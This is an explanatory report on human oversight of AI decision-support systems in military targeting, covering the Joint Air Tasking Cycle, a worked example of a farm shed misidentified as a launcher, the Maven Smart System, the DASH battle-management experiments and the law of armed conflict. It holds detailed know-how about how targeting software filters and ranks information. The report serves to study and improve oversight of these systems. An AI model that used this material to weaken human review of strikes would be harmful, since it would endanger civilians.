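# Human oversight of AI-compiled information in military decisions

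## What the systems do and where people stand in the process

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to gather, interpret or rank information for a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and intelligence work, but most of the public debate is about targeting, which means working out what to attack, with what weapon and in what order. In targeting, the software combines reports, images, signals and records from many sources into one picture or list (data aggregation). It then recommends a target, a ranking or a course of action (a proposed way to carry out a military task, including the forces, order and timing) to an officer. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are a different subject, because with an AI-DSS a person formally makes the decision. The value of human oversight depends on how much of that decision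 is still open when it reaches the person.

### From collection to assessment

Militaries use AI within a much older procedure for choosing targets, usually called the targeting cycle. Sensors and informants supply information, analysts interpret it, and staff officers propose targets and match weapons to them. A commander approves some of the proposals, forces attack, and analysts assess the damage to inform the next round.

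US forces plan most of their air strikes through the Joint Air Tasking Cycle. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the cycle into six stages, some of which overlap. The cycle runs for 72 hours, from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What the staff do | What they produce |
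|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into direction for the air staff | Air operations directive |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Study, propose and rank targets | Prioritized target list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Choose weapons for each target, then aircraft and crews | Master air attack plan |
| Production of orders | 18 to 12 | Write out refuelling, call signs, frequencies and airspace rules | Air tasking order |
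| Execution | The day itself | Fly the missions and adapt to events | Sorties |
| Assessment | During and after | Work out what each attack achieved | Damage assessment, which feeds the next target list |

The second row matters most for oversight because that is where a ranking first gets official standing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in recent practice before AI, staffs built the target list mostly in Excel and PowerPoint, and different commands ended up with different versions. They count removing these version errors, which can kill civilians or friendly troops, among the main benefits of an AI-DSS. So at least some of the time, the fair comparison for the software is a tired staff working from an outdated spreadsheet.

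This 72-hour routine is deliberate targeting, which is for targets that the staff know about well in advance. Dynamic targeting is for those that appear unexpectedly, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel. The staff have much less time to answer the same questions, and only a few aircraft stand by for this work.

An analyst studies images, intercepted communications and reports, and writes down what a place is and who uses it. A reviewer, often a senior analyst or a targeting officer, checks a recommendation before a commander acts on it. A military lawyer advises whether the proposed attack would comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, including on the expected harm to civilians, but does not approve the strike. The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the authority, makes the decision and is responsible for the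 result. In a small headquarters, one officer may be both analyst and reviewer, which removes a check even though the formal process stays the same.

### How raw feeds become a ranked list

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-DSS by six functions. It gathers data of all kinds in one store, generates insights for a particular user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares the store with other authorized users, and connects directly to other military systems. The first two functions produce the list of possible targets.

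The information that AI compiles for military decisions comes from several programs. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute, lists separate AI tools for combining intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, drawing up courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. In an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), tools like these work in sequence, so a mistake in one tool's output becomes part of the next tool's input.

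Suppose that three years ago an armoured unit repaired vehicles in a long shed with a fenced yard on the edge of a town. The unit has since left, and a farm machinery dealer has moved in. The software will later label the place Site 114.

The software first ingests the data, converting feeds from incompatible formats and attaching a time, a place and a source to each item. The record of where an item came from, when it was collected and how it was changed is its provenance. For the shed, the store holds a satellite image from this morning, a radio emission from last night (located only to within 400 metres), the old military database entry, and a line in a civilian business directory whose coordinates mark the road gate, 300 metres from the shed. The satellite passed only once, so the store has no image of customers arriving at noon. What a local unit knows about the shed may be in a slide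 deck that never reaches the store. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to such data, more than software development, is the main obstacle to the uses they studied.

The next step is detection. A detector is a neural network that developers train on pictures in which people have marked and named objects. For each object it detects in a new image, it outputs a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards any box that scores below a threshold somebody has chosen. In the yard, the detector marks a military truck at 0.71 and a launcher on a trailer at 0.54. The "launcher" is a grain auger, a long tube on wheels. The software keeps it because the threshold is 0.5, but would have discarded it if the threshold were 0.6. A score of 0.54 does not mean a 54% chance of being right unless somebody has tested the detector and adjusted its scores to behave like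 probabilities. The yard also holds four combine harvesters, which the detector does not mark because its training pictures covered military objects and it has no label for a harvester. Its output therefore omits the best clue to what the place is, although the harvesters are still visible in the picture.

Then the software has to work out which records describe the same thing. A common method compares two records feature by feature and adjusts the odds of a match each time. Suppose that two records of the same place agree on position to within 50 metres nine times in ten, while records of two different places do so one time in a hundred. Agreement then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.9/0.01, or 90. Disagreement multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, so the odds fall to about a tenth. The old military entry lies within 50 metres of the shed, so the software links the two. The directory line is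 300 metres away, so the software treats it as a different place. The radio emission could have come from anywhere in half the neighbourhood, but the shed is now the only military record in that area, so the software attaches the emission to it. The emission then looks like independent evidence that the shed is military, although the software attached it there because of the old entry. In RUSI's judgement, faulty historical data also appears to have led to the 2026 US strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

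Scoring turns the merged record into a number. The simplest form is a weighted sum, for instance

score = 0.5 × threat + 0.3 × confidence + 0.2 × urgency.

Site 114, the shed, has a threat value of 0.8 (launchers are dangerous), a confidence of 0.6 and an urgency of 0.9 (launchers move). With weights of 0.5 for threat, 0.3 for confidence and 0.2 for urgency, it scores 0.76. Site 207, a fuel depot elsewhere, has values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, so it scores 0.70 and ranks lower. If the weights for threat and confidence are swapped, the shed scores 0.72 and the depot 0.74, so the depot ranks higher even though nothing about either site has changed. Somebody chose the weights, perhaps months earlier and perhaps at a company, and the officer looking at the list may not know what they are. More elaborate systems learn the weights from past decisions, which makes them even harder to determine.

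Suppose the system scores 1,900 merged objects, the screen shows the top 50, and Site 114 ranks ninth. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes the summary on the site's card: "Probable launcher at armoured unit's repair workshop; radio activity overnight." Each part of the summary has a source in the store, but the summary is misleading because it omits the age of the database entry and the 400-metre uncertainty, and turns 0.54 into "probable". Language models can also add information that no source contains.

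An analyst now looks at the site for the first time. Real systems vary, and in many of them people also check detections as they come in or watch the drone video themselves. But in a process like this one, the sensor's coverage, the detection threshold, the matching rule, the scoring weights and the summary have each removed information before anyone looks. The analyst can recover some of it, and she may recognize the harvesters if she opens the image at full size. The directory line is much harder to recover because nothing on the card leads to it, and she would have to suspect that it existed before looking for it.

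### The Maven Smart System

The main working example is the Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, which US forces use to combine intelligence and manage targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up by memo in April 2017. The project's first task was only to mark objects in drone video for analysts, using computer vision. By that December, people had labelled 150,000 images for it, and analysts supporting missions against the Islamic State had an early version. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse after staff protests in 2018, and Palantir took over.

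The platform around those detection models came later. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022 the platform was central to the corps's targeting, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports new uses beyond targeting, in logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

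More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). About a year earlier, the official figure was 20,000 active users, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, about 13,000 people had accounts in 2024, and roughly 2,500 of them logged in at least a few times a week.

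On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that forces must not strike. Staff can approve or reject targets, put them in order and, after a human approval, send the details directly to the system that controls artillery fire. Maven is a platform that hosts many tools, connects to AI models from outside companies and runs on Amazon's cloud. RUSI stresses that it does not take in raw data and produce a finished, approved target, which is a fair correction to a lot of press coverage. Because Maven combines many tools, it has no single error rate, only the error rates of its parts and of the way they combine.

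Reports differ slightly on how many data feeds the project uses. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, gives more than 179. A less precise figure of more than 150 also circulates, which is consistent with the first. Central Command already had 179 feeds in 2024, so the current number may well be higher. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the number grows because more data makes better AI tools possible, better tools make the data easier to use, and users then want more sources.

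Maven has included language models since late 2024. Before that, its AI mostly detected objects in images. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, describes how analysts go through satellite images and drone footage in Maven before the data goes to language models, which help identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for superiors. Manson credits the models with a large rise in the number of targets the system can process in a day. The one-page reports may be the bigger change for superiors, who may now read a model's account of the evidence instead of an analyst's.

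It is not entirely clear which models do this work today. For a long time the main one was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. But according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use,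 embedded in Maven, as recently as the week before the department announced an end to its use.

Michael had a reason to present the move as finished, and the BBC's sources are mostly anonymous, but the two accounts agree on the end state. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* also quotes the department's own statement that it has stopped using Anthropic's products. The system therefore probably now runs on ChatGPT and Grok, perhaps with other models. But if a senior official and the people working with the system can disagree for weeks about which model is running, a reviewer should not assume that she knows. This matters because the results of testing how often one model drops a caveat from its summaries would not apply to its replacement.

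The next change, already under way, is agentic analytics, in which AI agents plan their own steps, query data and use tools instead of answering one question at a time. A chatbot asked about Site 114 summarizes the card. An agent might search three databases, request older images, discard two of them as cloudy and then propose a strike. Each of those choices further filters what the human reader sees. Palantir already offers a tool for building such agents inside Maven. Guardrails are technical or procedural limits on what an AI system may read, conclude, show or do, and agents need more of them than detectors do.

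Other countries have built or bought similar systems. Ukraine's Delta gathers reports from drones, sensors and people onto a shared digital map. Kropyva, a tablet application that Ukrainian volunteers developed for artillery units, shows positions and calculates firing data, but is more a mapping and ballistics tool than an AI one. Israel's Gospel and Lavender propose targets. Poland signed for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The five-year contract is worth about $300 million and covers every service branch, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The Polish minister has promised that the servers and data will stay in Polish hands.

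### What is left for a person to decide

"AI-assisted targeting" covers four acts that fail in different ways: detection, ranking, recommendation and decision. Detection is a claim about the world, such as that there is a launcher at these coordinates, and a better photograph can refute it. Ranking is a claim about importance, which no photograph can refute because it depends on weights that somebody chose. A recommendation is a proposal to act, so a reviewer has to compare it with the alternatives, including doing nothing. The decision commits forces and carries legal responsibility. A reviewer who checks only whether the object in the picture is a launcher has checked the detection but not the ranking, the recommendation or the decision.

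Ranking deserves the most suspicion, I'd-rather-not-look-at-the-weights habits being what they are in any busy office.

Of the 1,900 objects in the example, 50 appear on the screen, and an analyst might open 20 in a shift. No person judges the other 1,880. If the fuel depot is ranked 60th, it is left out without anyone having decided to reject it. The order of the 50 also matters, because analysts look at the top items first, when they are most alert, and aircraft go to those items first.

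Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). That can be true of every strike even when software determines which options the humans choose from. Human staffs rank targets too, and nobody can inspect how much weight each officer gives to different factors. Software could make those weights easier to inspect, provided that somebody records them and shows them to the reviewer.

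With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. Maven's link to the artillery has a human in the loop because the fire order goes out only after a person approves it. But the phrase applies to one step at a time, so saying that a system has a human in the loop is incomplete without naming the step. The same system can have a person in the loop for the fire order, a person on the loop for detection, and no one overseeing how records are matched.

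A person who is well placed to review a machine's advice can still trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The analyst who passes Site 114 without opening the image makes an error of commission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, rejecting a machine's output when it should have been followed.

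GZERO Media recounts Manson's description of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, was won over, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Whether this was automation bias depends on whether he relied on the machine more than its accuracy justified. If nearly all those targets were sound, his early scepticism may have been the mistake and the clicking reasonable. The story does not include how often the machine was right, and the targeter had too little information to find out.

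## Is it true that human analysts cannot keep pace?

People usually defend an officer who clicks "accept" on one target after another by saying that nobody could do the work by hand any more. At a conference in 2026, American defence officials said that they collect data faster than they can turn it into usable intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov, Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency added that autonomous systems leave less time to process the data before forces have to act. Lieutenant General Michelle Schmidt, the US Army's intelligence chief, wants the Army to see, understand, decide and act faster than any potential threat.

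One analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar, a satellite company, according to its technology chief. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the chief gave CSIS researchers this figure in 2022. The Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more imagery than Maxar does. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage.

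The argument is strongest where nobody would look at the material without software. An image that no one opens may show a launcher that fires the next morning, and a reviewer cannot correct errors in material she never receives. An opponent with faster software may also strike first. Slowing a system down so that people can check it can therefore also lead to deaths, though these are less visible.

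This argument contains three claims: there is too much data to read, too little time to act, and too many options to compare. A headquarters can face any one of these problems without the others, and they have different remedies.

### Too much data to read

Taken literally, the claim is true. In 2022, one analyst would have needed 85 years to examine a single day of Maxar's imagery, so keeping up with that one company's satellites would have taken about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). But hardly any decision requires someone to examine all of it, because most of the images show places where nobody plans to act. A staff needs a filter that finds the small share worth a person's time. An AI detector can do this, although analysts will then probably not look at whatever it misses.

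The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven recognizing objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still quoting these numbers in 2026, during the war with Iran. It also cited an experimental Air Force targeting tool that in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier figure of about 80% for Maven's algorithm, a week after its first combat trials. The 80% and 60% figures come from different tests, probably of different difficulty, so they don't show that Maven got worse.

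The 60% figure is out of date, but no newer official figure seems to be public. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no accuracy rate. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance against Iran.

Software can be worse than an analyst on every image and still be worth using. Suppose that analysts have time for 5% of the images and find 84% of the objects in them, while software searches all the images and finds 60%. The analysts would then find only 4.2% of all the objects. At a site that an analyst has time to study, the analyst would still do better. These figures also leave out false alarms, which somebody has to check. The software does worst against an opponent who hides. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times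 carried, that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are under camouflage.

Much of the delay comes from gathering data rather than reading it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that in the years before such software his people spent about 3% of their time on analysis and 97% on getting "the damn data together". This is a rough guess from someone with a stake in the answer, but Ryckman similarly complains that valuable intelligence sits in systems that do not connect.

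Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their conclusion about data access on two case studies, on supplying ammunition to Army artillery and on the Joint Air Tasking Cycle. They describe a planner who needs four long-range missiles for one target. A squadron has two free pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each. The squadron knows whether those pilots are currently qualified on that missile, but unless its records reach the shared store, someone has to ask the squadron, and reading faster does not help with that.

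Both cases concern information about a force's own aircraft, crews and shells, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the US military has made significant progress over two decades in sharing intelligence and surveillance data. So their finding weakens the claim that planning staffs have too much data more than it weakens the same claim about imagery analysts.

The best-known evidence that software closes the gap comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven in the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The paper is about how the corps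 got the system built and gives no target counts, times or error rates for either group, so readers cannot tell what "matched" means. Many of the people who could explain it helped build the system.

The two groups also did different work. The corps took part in simulations and live-fire exercises, whereas the 2003 cell worked against a real army. The 2,000 may include people doing jobs that the corps assigns to staff outside its team of 20. Maven also gave the corps AI detection and direct access to satellite data at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of having the data in one place. A fair test would add a third team with the same connected data but no AI, and nobody seems to have published one. The saving in staff is probably real and large, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is a hundredfold.

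### Too little time to act

Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS's source for the fivefold increase, and for an earlier tenfold increase from computer vision, is one unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Project Maven. The public accounts do not define "process", which could mean finding a target, sorting it or preparing it for approval. They also do not include how many of the 5,000 would be wrong.

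The 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, shows how much of that capacity a large war uses. It ran from 28 February to 5 May, according to the Pentagon statement in LaPorta's *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (2026). US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's total had passed 1,700 after 72 hours, according to Fox News' *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) reported that it had passed 5,000 after ten days, and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reported that it had passed 7,800 by 18 March.

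Subtracting each total from the next gives about 350 targets a day for the second and third days, 470 a day for the following week, and 350 a day from then to 18 March. Al-Monitor, citing CSIS, likewise reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day. If Maven really could process 5,000 targets a day, it could supply at least ten times as many as US forces struck. Something other than Maven's capacity set the pace after the first day, perhaps the number of aircraft, the stock of weapons or the commander's plan.

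Advance planning, rather than machine speed, may explain how many targets US forces struck on the first day, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Sentinel's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describing the day as the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first-day figure "doesn't have to be because of AI", though she has separately reported that US forces were using Maven. If Caine is right, staff had judged most of those targets well before the aircraft took off. A commander may have excellent reasons to hit air defences and missile sites all at once, before the other side can respond, but that still leaves plenty of time beforehand to decide what to hit. The school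 at Minab was among the first day's targets, and if an outdated record led to that strike, people had months to check it.

Time does run short elsewhere. A launcher that has just left a tunnel may be gone within the hour. Deliberate planning can also be too slow, because the staff lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day, and one late addition can mean moving aircraft, crews and tankers across the whole plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one of them saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen new priority targets that the staff already had on file. Franks needed a faster way to rearrange flights, which software could provide without anybody judging a target more quickly.

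Commanders can often choose how fast a campaign goes. An opponent can force the pace, as Schmidt's argument assumes, but a fixed target such as a headquarters building does not, nor does a daily quota of strikes. In their ammunition study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that planners could use the time AI saves either to respond faster or to review plans for longer than they can now. But they also expect pressure against longer review, because AI does not speed up every step equally, and leaders who see some steps finish in seconds may underestimate how long the judgement calls still take. Officers may also cross-check less because they believe the system has already done it.

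### Too many options to compare

Some planning problems do have too many possible solutions for people to compare. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten aircraft with ten targets, before anyone adds tankers, escorts and timings. Delivery companies routinely use software to solve such problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that similar methods could cut the time to allocate aircraft from the current 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. A schedule is also much easier to check than to make. A person or a simple program can confirm that each aircraft meets its tanker and that each crew has the right qualification.

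Checking whether a proposed attack makes tactical sense is harder. The US Air Force has tested software on such problems in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built prototype tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of unaided battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The official results of the three 2025 experiments are in Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, so these are more announcements than research papers.

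| Experiment | Task | Speed | Number of options | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Three times as many valid solutions | Software about level with people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for a known target | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Software about level with people |
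| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan sequences of actions that fit the commander's intent | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | No figure published | Best system's plans 97% viable, people's 48% |

In DASH-1, four companies and a military coding team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first went through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. Part of the sevenfold gain may therefore come from practice on the first scenario. The account omits the number of participants and the actual error rate.

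Six companies and one military team took part in DASH-2. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. According to the announcement, in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Developers may be able to fix such tools quickly, but without that change about three in ten of those recommendations were invalid.

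Major General Robert Claude was more cautious than the announcement. He told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold and notes that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor when the weather is cloudy. To catch that error, a reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target and check the forecast. The announcement's claim that the software was as accurate as people may still be true, since human plans also contain mistakes,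 but the announcement does not give the human error rate.

DASH-3 seems to show the opposite. Teams from six companies and the military worked with American, Canadian and British operators, and the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. The organizers observed no hallucinations, meaning outputs the model had made up. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems across air, sea, space and cyberspace, allowed them an hour and kept them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the best software retained information that people forgot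 under pressure. The company whose system scored 97% had also converted all the spreadsheets and narratives in those documents into a form its software could use.

A partly inexperienced group scored 48% on problems designed to overwhelm them, while the best of several systems scored 97% after a lot of human preparation. The gap is still large, and people in real wars also face unfamiliar problems while tired. But the gap does not show that developers have fixed the flaws of DASH-2. The simulation did not fully include weather, and controllers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The account does not mention whether the judges would have noticed an infrared weapon under cloud, the kind of mistake General Claude described.

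The published accounts also leave out the scores of the average and worst systems in DASH-3, how many plans the judges assessed, what counted as viable, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. None of them reports how many flawed plans the battle managers caught, which is the worst gap for oversight. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a newer round in which a crew worked under a Space Force officer and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. That account, from September 2026, gives no figures for speed, options or errors, although software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured each trial as it ran.

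Producing plans faster does not reduce the time needed to check them. If a reviewer needs three minutes to check a plan, whether a person or software wrote it, then by General Claude's figures three human plans would take 16 minutes to write and nine to check, or 25 minutes in total. Three software plans would take a few seconds to write and the same nine minutes to check, so the software's 400-fold advantage would shrink to a little under threefold. Checking all ten of the software's plans would take 30 minutes, longer than the 25 minutes needed to write and check the three human plans. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step cannot bring the total time below what the other steps take. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for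 operational use.

Because a commander needs only one good plan, a reviewer could check just the top-ranked one and keep most of the speed. The software's ranking would then determine the plan, and the other 299 options for that problem would give the commander no more choice. A reviewer who compares three quite different plans probably learns more than one who has 300 and opens the first. DASH-2 is also a reason for caution, because matching weapons to targets is close to the work that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI is unlikely to do reliably and experienced people should keep doing.

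### Does this decision need machine speed?

Someone who has to arrange oversight can put the following questions to the people asking for speed.

1. What sets the deadline? An incoming missile sets its own, which is why air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have been able to fire automatically since the 1980s. The next air tasking order allows hours. If the deadline is a number of strikes per day, the commander can change it.
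2. What would an hour's delay cost, and what would a day's? A launcher may have driven away by then, but a missile factory will still be there.
3. Which step takes up the time now? Somebody should measure this before buying anything. If staff spend most of it calling squadrons or copying data between systems, connecting the data may solve the problem without adding any AI recommendations to check.
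4. How long does a person need to check one recommendation, including any facts that it leaves out? That time belongs in every comparison between the software and a human team.
5. Can the force act on the extra output? If it can strike 400 targets a day, a list of 5,000 contains 4,600 that nobody needs to approve today.
6. Where does the saved time go? If the headquarters spends all of it on more targets, each target gets no more review than before.

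The deadline may come from the software. Site 114, the shed with the farm machinery, counts as urgent only because a detector mistook a grain auger for a launcher. The reviewer's deadline depends on the detection she is supposed to check. If she accepts the deadline, she may not have time to find out that there is no launcher. She can ask when the next satellite will pass over. If the object is still in the same spot two days later, there was no need to hurry, whatever it is.

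## Deciding what must be left to a person: law and policy

A reviewer who has two days to review Site 114, the shed with the farm machinery, still needs to know what she is obliged to do in that time. The law of armed conflict binds her whatever software her headquarters uses. National policy adds rules about particular kinds of machine, and the American rules mostly concern weapons. Both law and policy are far more exact about the moment of attack than about the earlier sorting and ranking, where an AI-DSS is mostly used.

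### What the law asks of people who plan an attack

The rule of distinction allows forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty of precaution requires them to find out enough to apply the other two rules.

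Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces.

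At Site 114 the duty plainly covers the commander, and almost certainly the staff officers who put the shed on the target list. It probably doesn't cover the engineer who set the detection threshold at 0.5, because the engineer planned no attack and had never heard of the shed. So the people who must do the checking join the process late and may know nothing about the choices others made earlier.

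Under Article 57, an attacker that can choose between several military objectives offering a similar military advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The score that ranked the shed above the fuel depot did not account for danger to civilians. An officer who works down that list from the top is therefore not applying this rule, even if she checks each item carefully, unless someone compares the danger to civilians separately.

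States largely agree that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the moment, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Time is one of those circumstances, so an officer with four minutes before a launcher fires is required to check less than one drawing up tomorrow's target list. Lawyers also judge an officer on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what emerged afterwards.

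Opening the image of Site 114 at full size takes perhaps a minute and would show the combine harvesters, so an officer with an hour would struggle to call that check impracticable. The line in the business directory is a harder case. A search for all records within 500 metres of the shed would return it, but someone defending the strike would point out that nothing on the target's card prompts the officer to run that search. A critic could answer that the headquarters bought the system precisely to make such records available. On that argument, better software increases the amount of checking that the law requires of its users.

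The treaty has no clause about deadlines that commanders set for themselves. Military considerations count, so the need for surprise may justify some haste, but a daily quota of strikes is a much weaker reason. Lack of time would be a poor defence where staff had months to plan, as they apparently did before the strike on the school at Minab.

### May a person rely on the machine's assessment?

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find broad agreement that the law lets people use automated tools for parts of these judgements. They find equally wide agreement that this reliance has limits, because people must keep some real agency over targeting decisions, but nobody has settled where the limits lie.

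Most of the thinking so far on what must be left to a person comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before switching it on, so the worry is whether that assessment will still be valid when the weapon fires, perhaps an hour later, and whether the user could foresee and control the effects. That test fits an AI decision-support system badly, because the system produces information, such as a ranked list, rather than using force. The list is an input to the officer's legal assessment, and the risk is that the officer treats it as the assessment itself.

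Human sources offer a better comparison. Commanders have always relied on scouts, informants and intelligence officers without repeating all their work, and hardly anybody thinks this breaks the law. Their reliance is reasonable when they have some idea how often the source is right and can question it. By that standard, an officer may use a machine's detection, but the officer looking at Site 114 cannot tell how reliable a detection with a score of 0.54 is. Conversely, if tests showed that a tool was better than the staff at estimating how many people are inside a building, an officer who refused to use it might be neglecting a feasible precaution. Blanchard and Bruun cite commentators who expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm, for example by mapping critical infrastructure.

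Proportionality is the legal judgement that software can help with least. A program can estimate that an attack on the shed at noon would kill six customers. Whether six deaths would be excessive depends on the military advantage of destroying the shed, and there is no common unit for measuring deaths against military advantage. Blanchard and Bruun report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and some specialists have warned that AI-DSS may weaken people's ability to make such judgements, which depend on values and on the particular case. The law requires a judgement about this particular shed and these customers, but the scoring formula applies the same weights to every site on the list.

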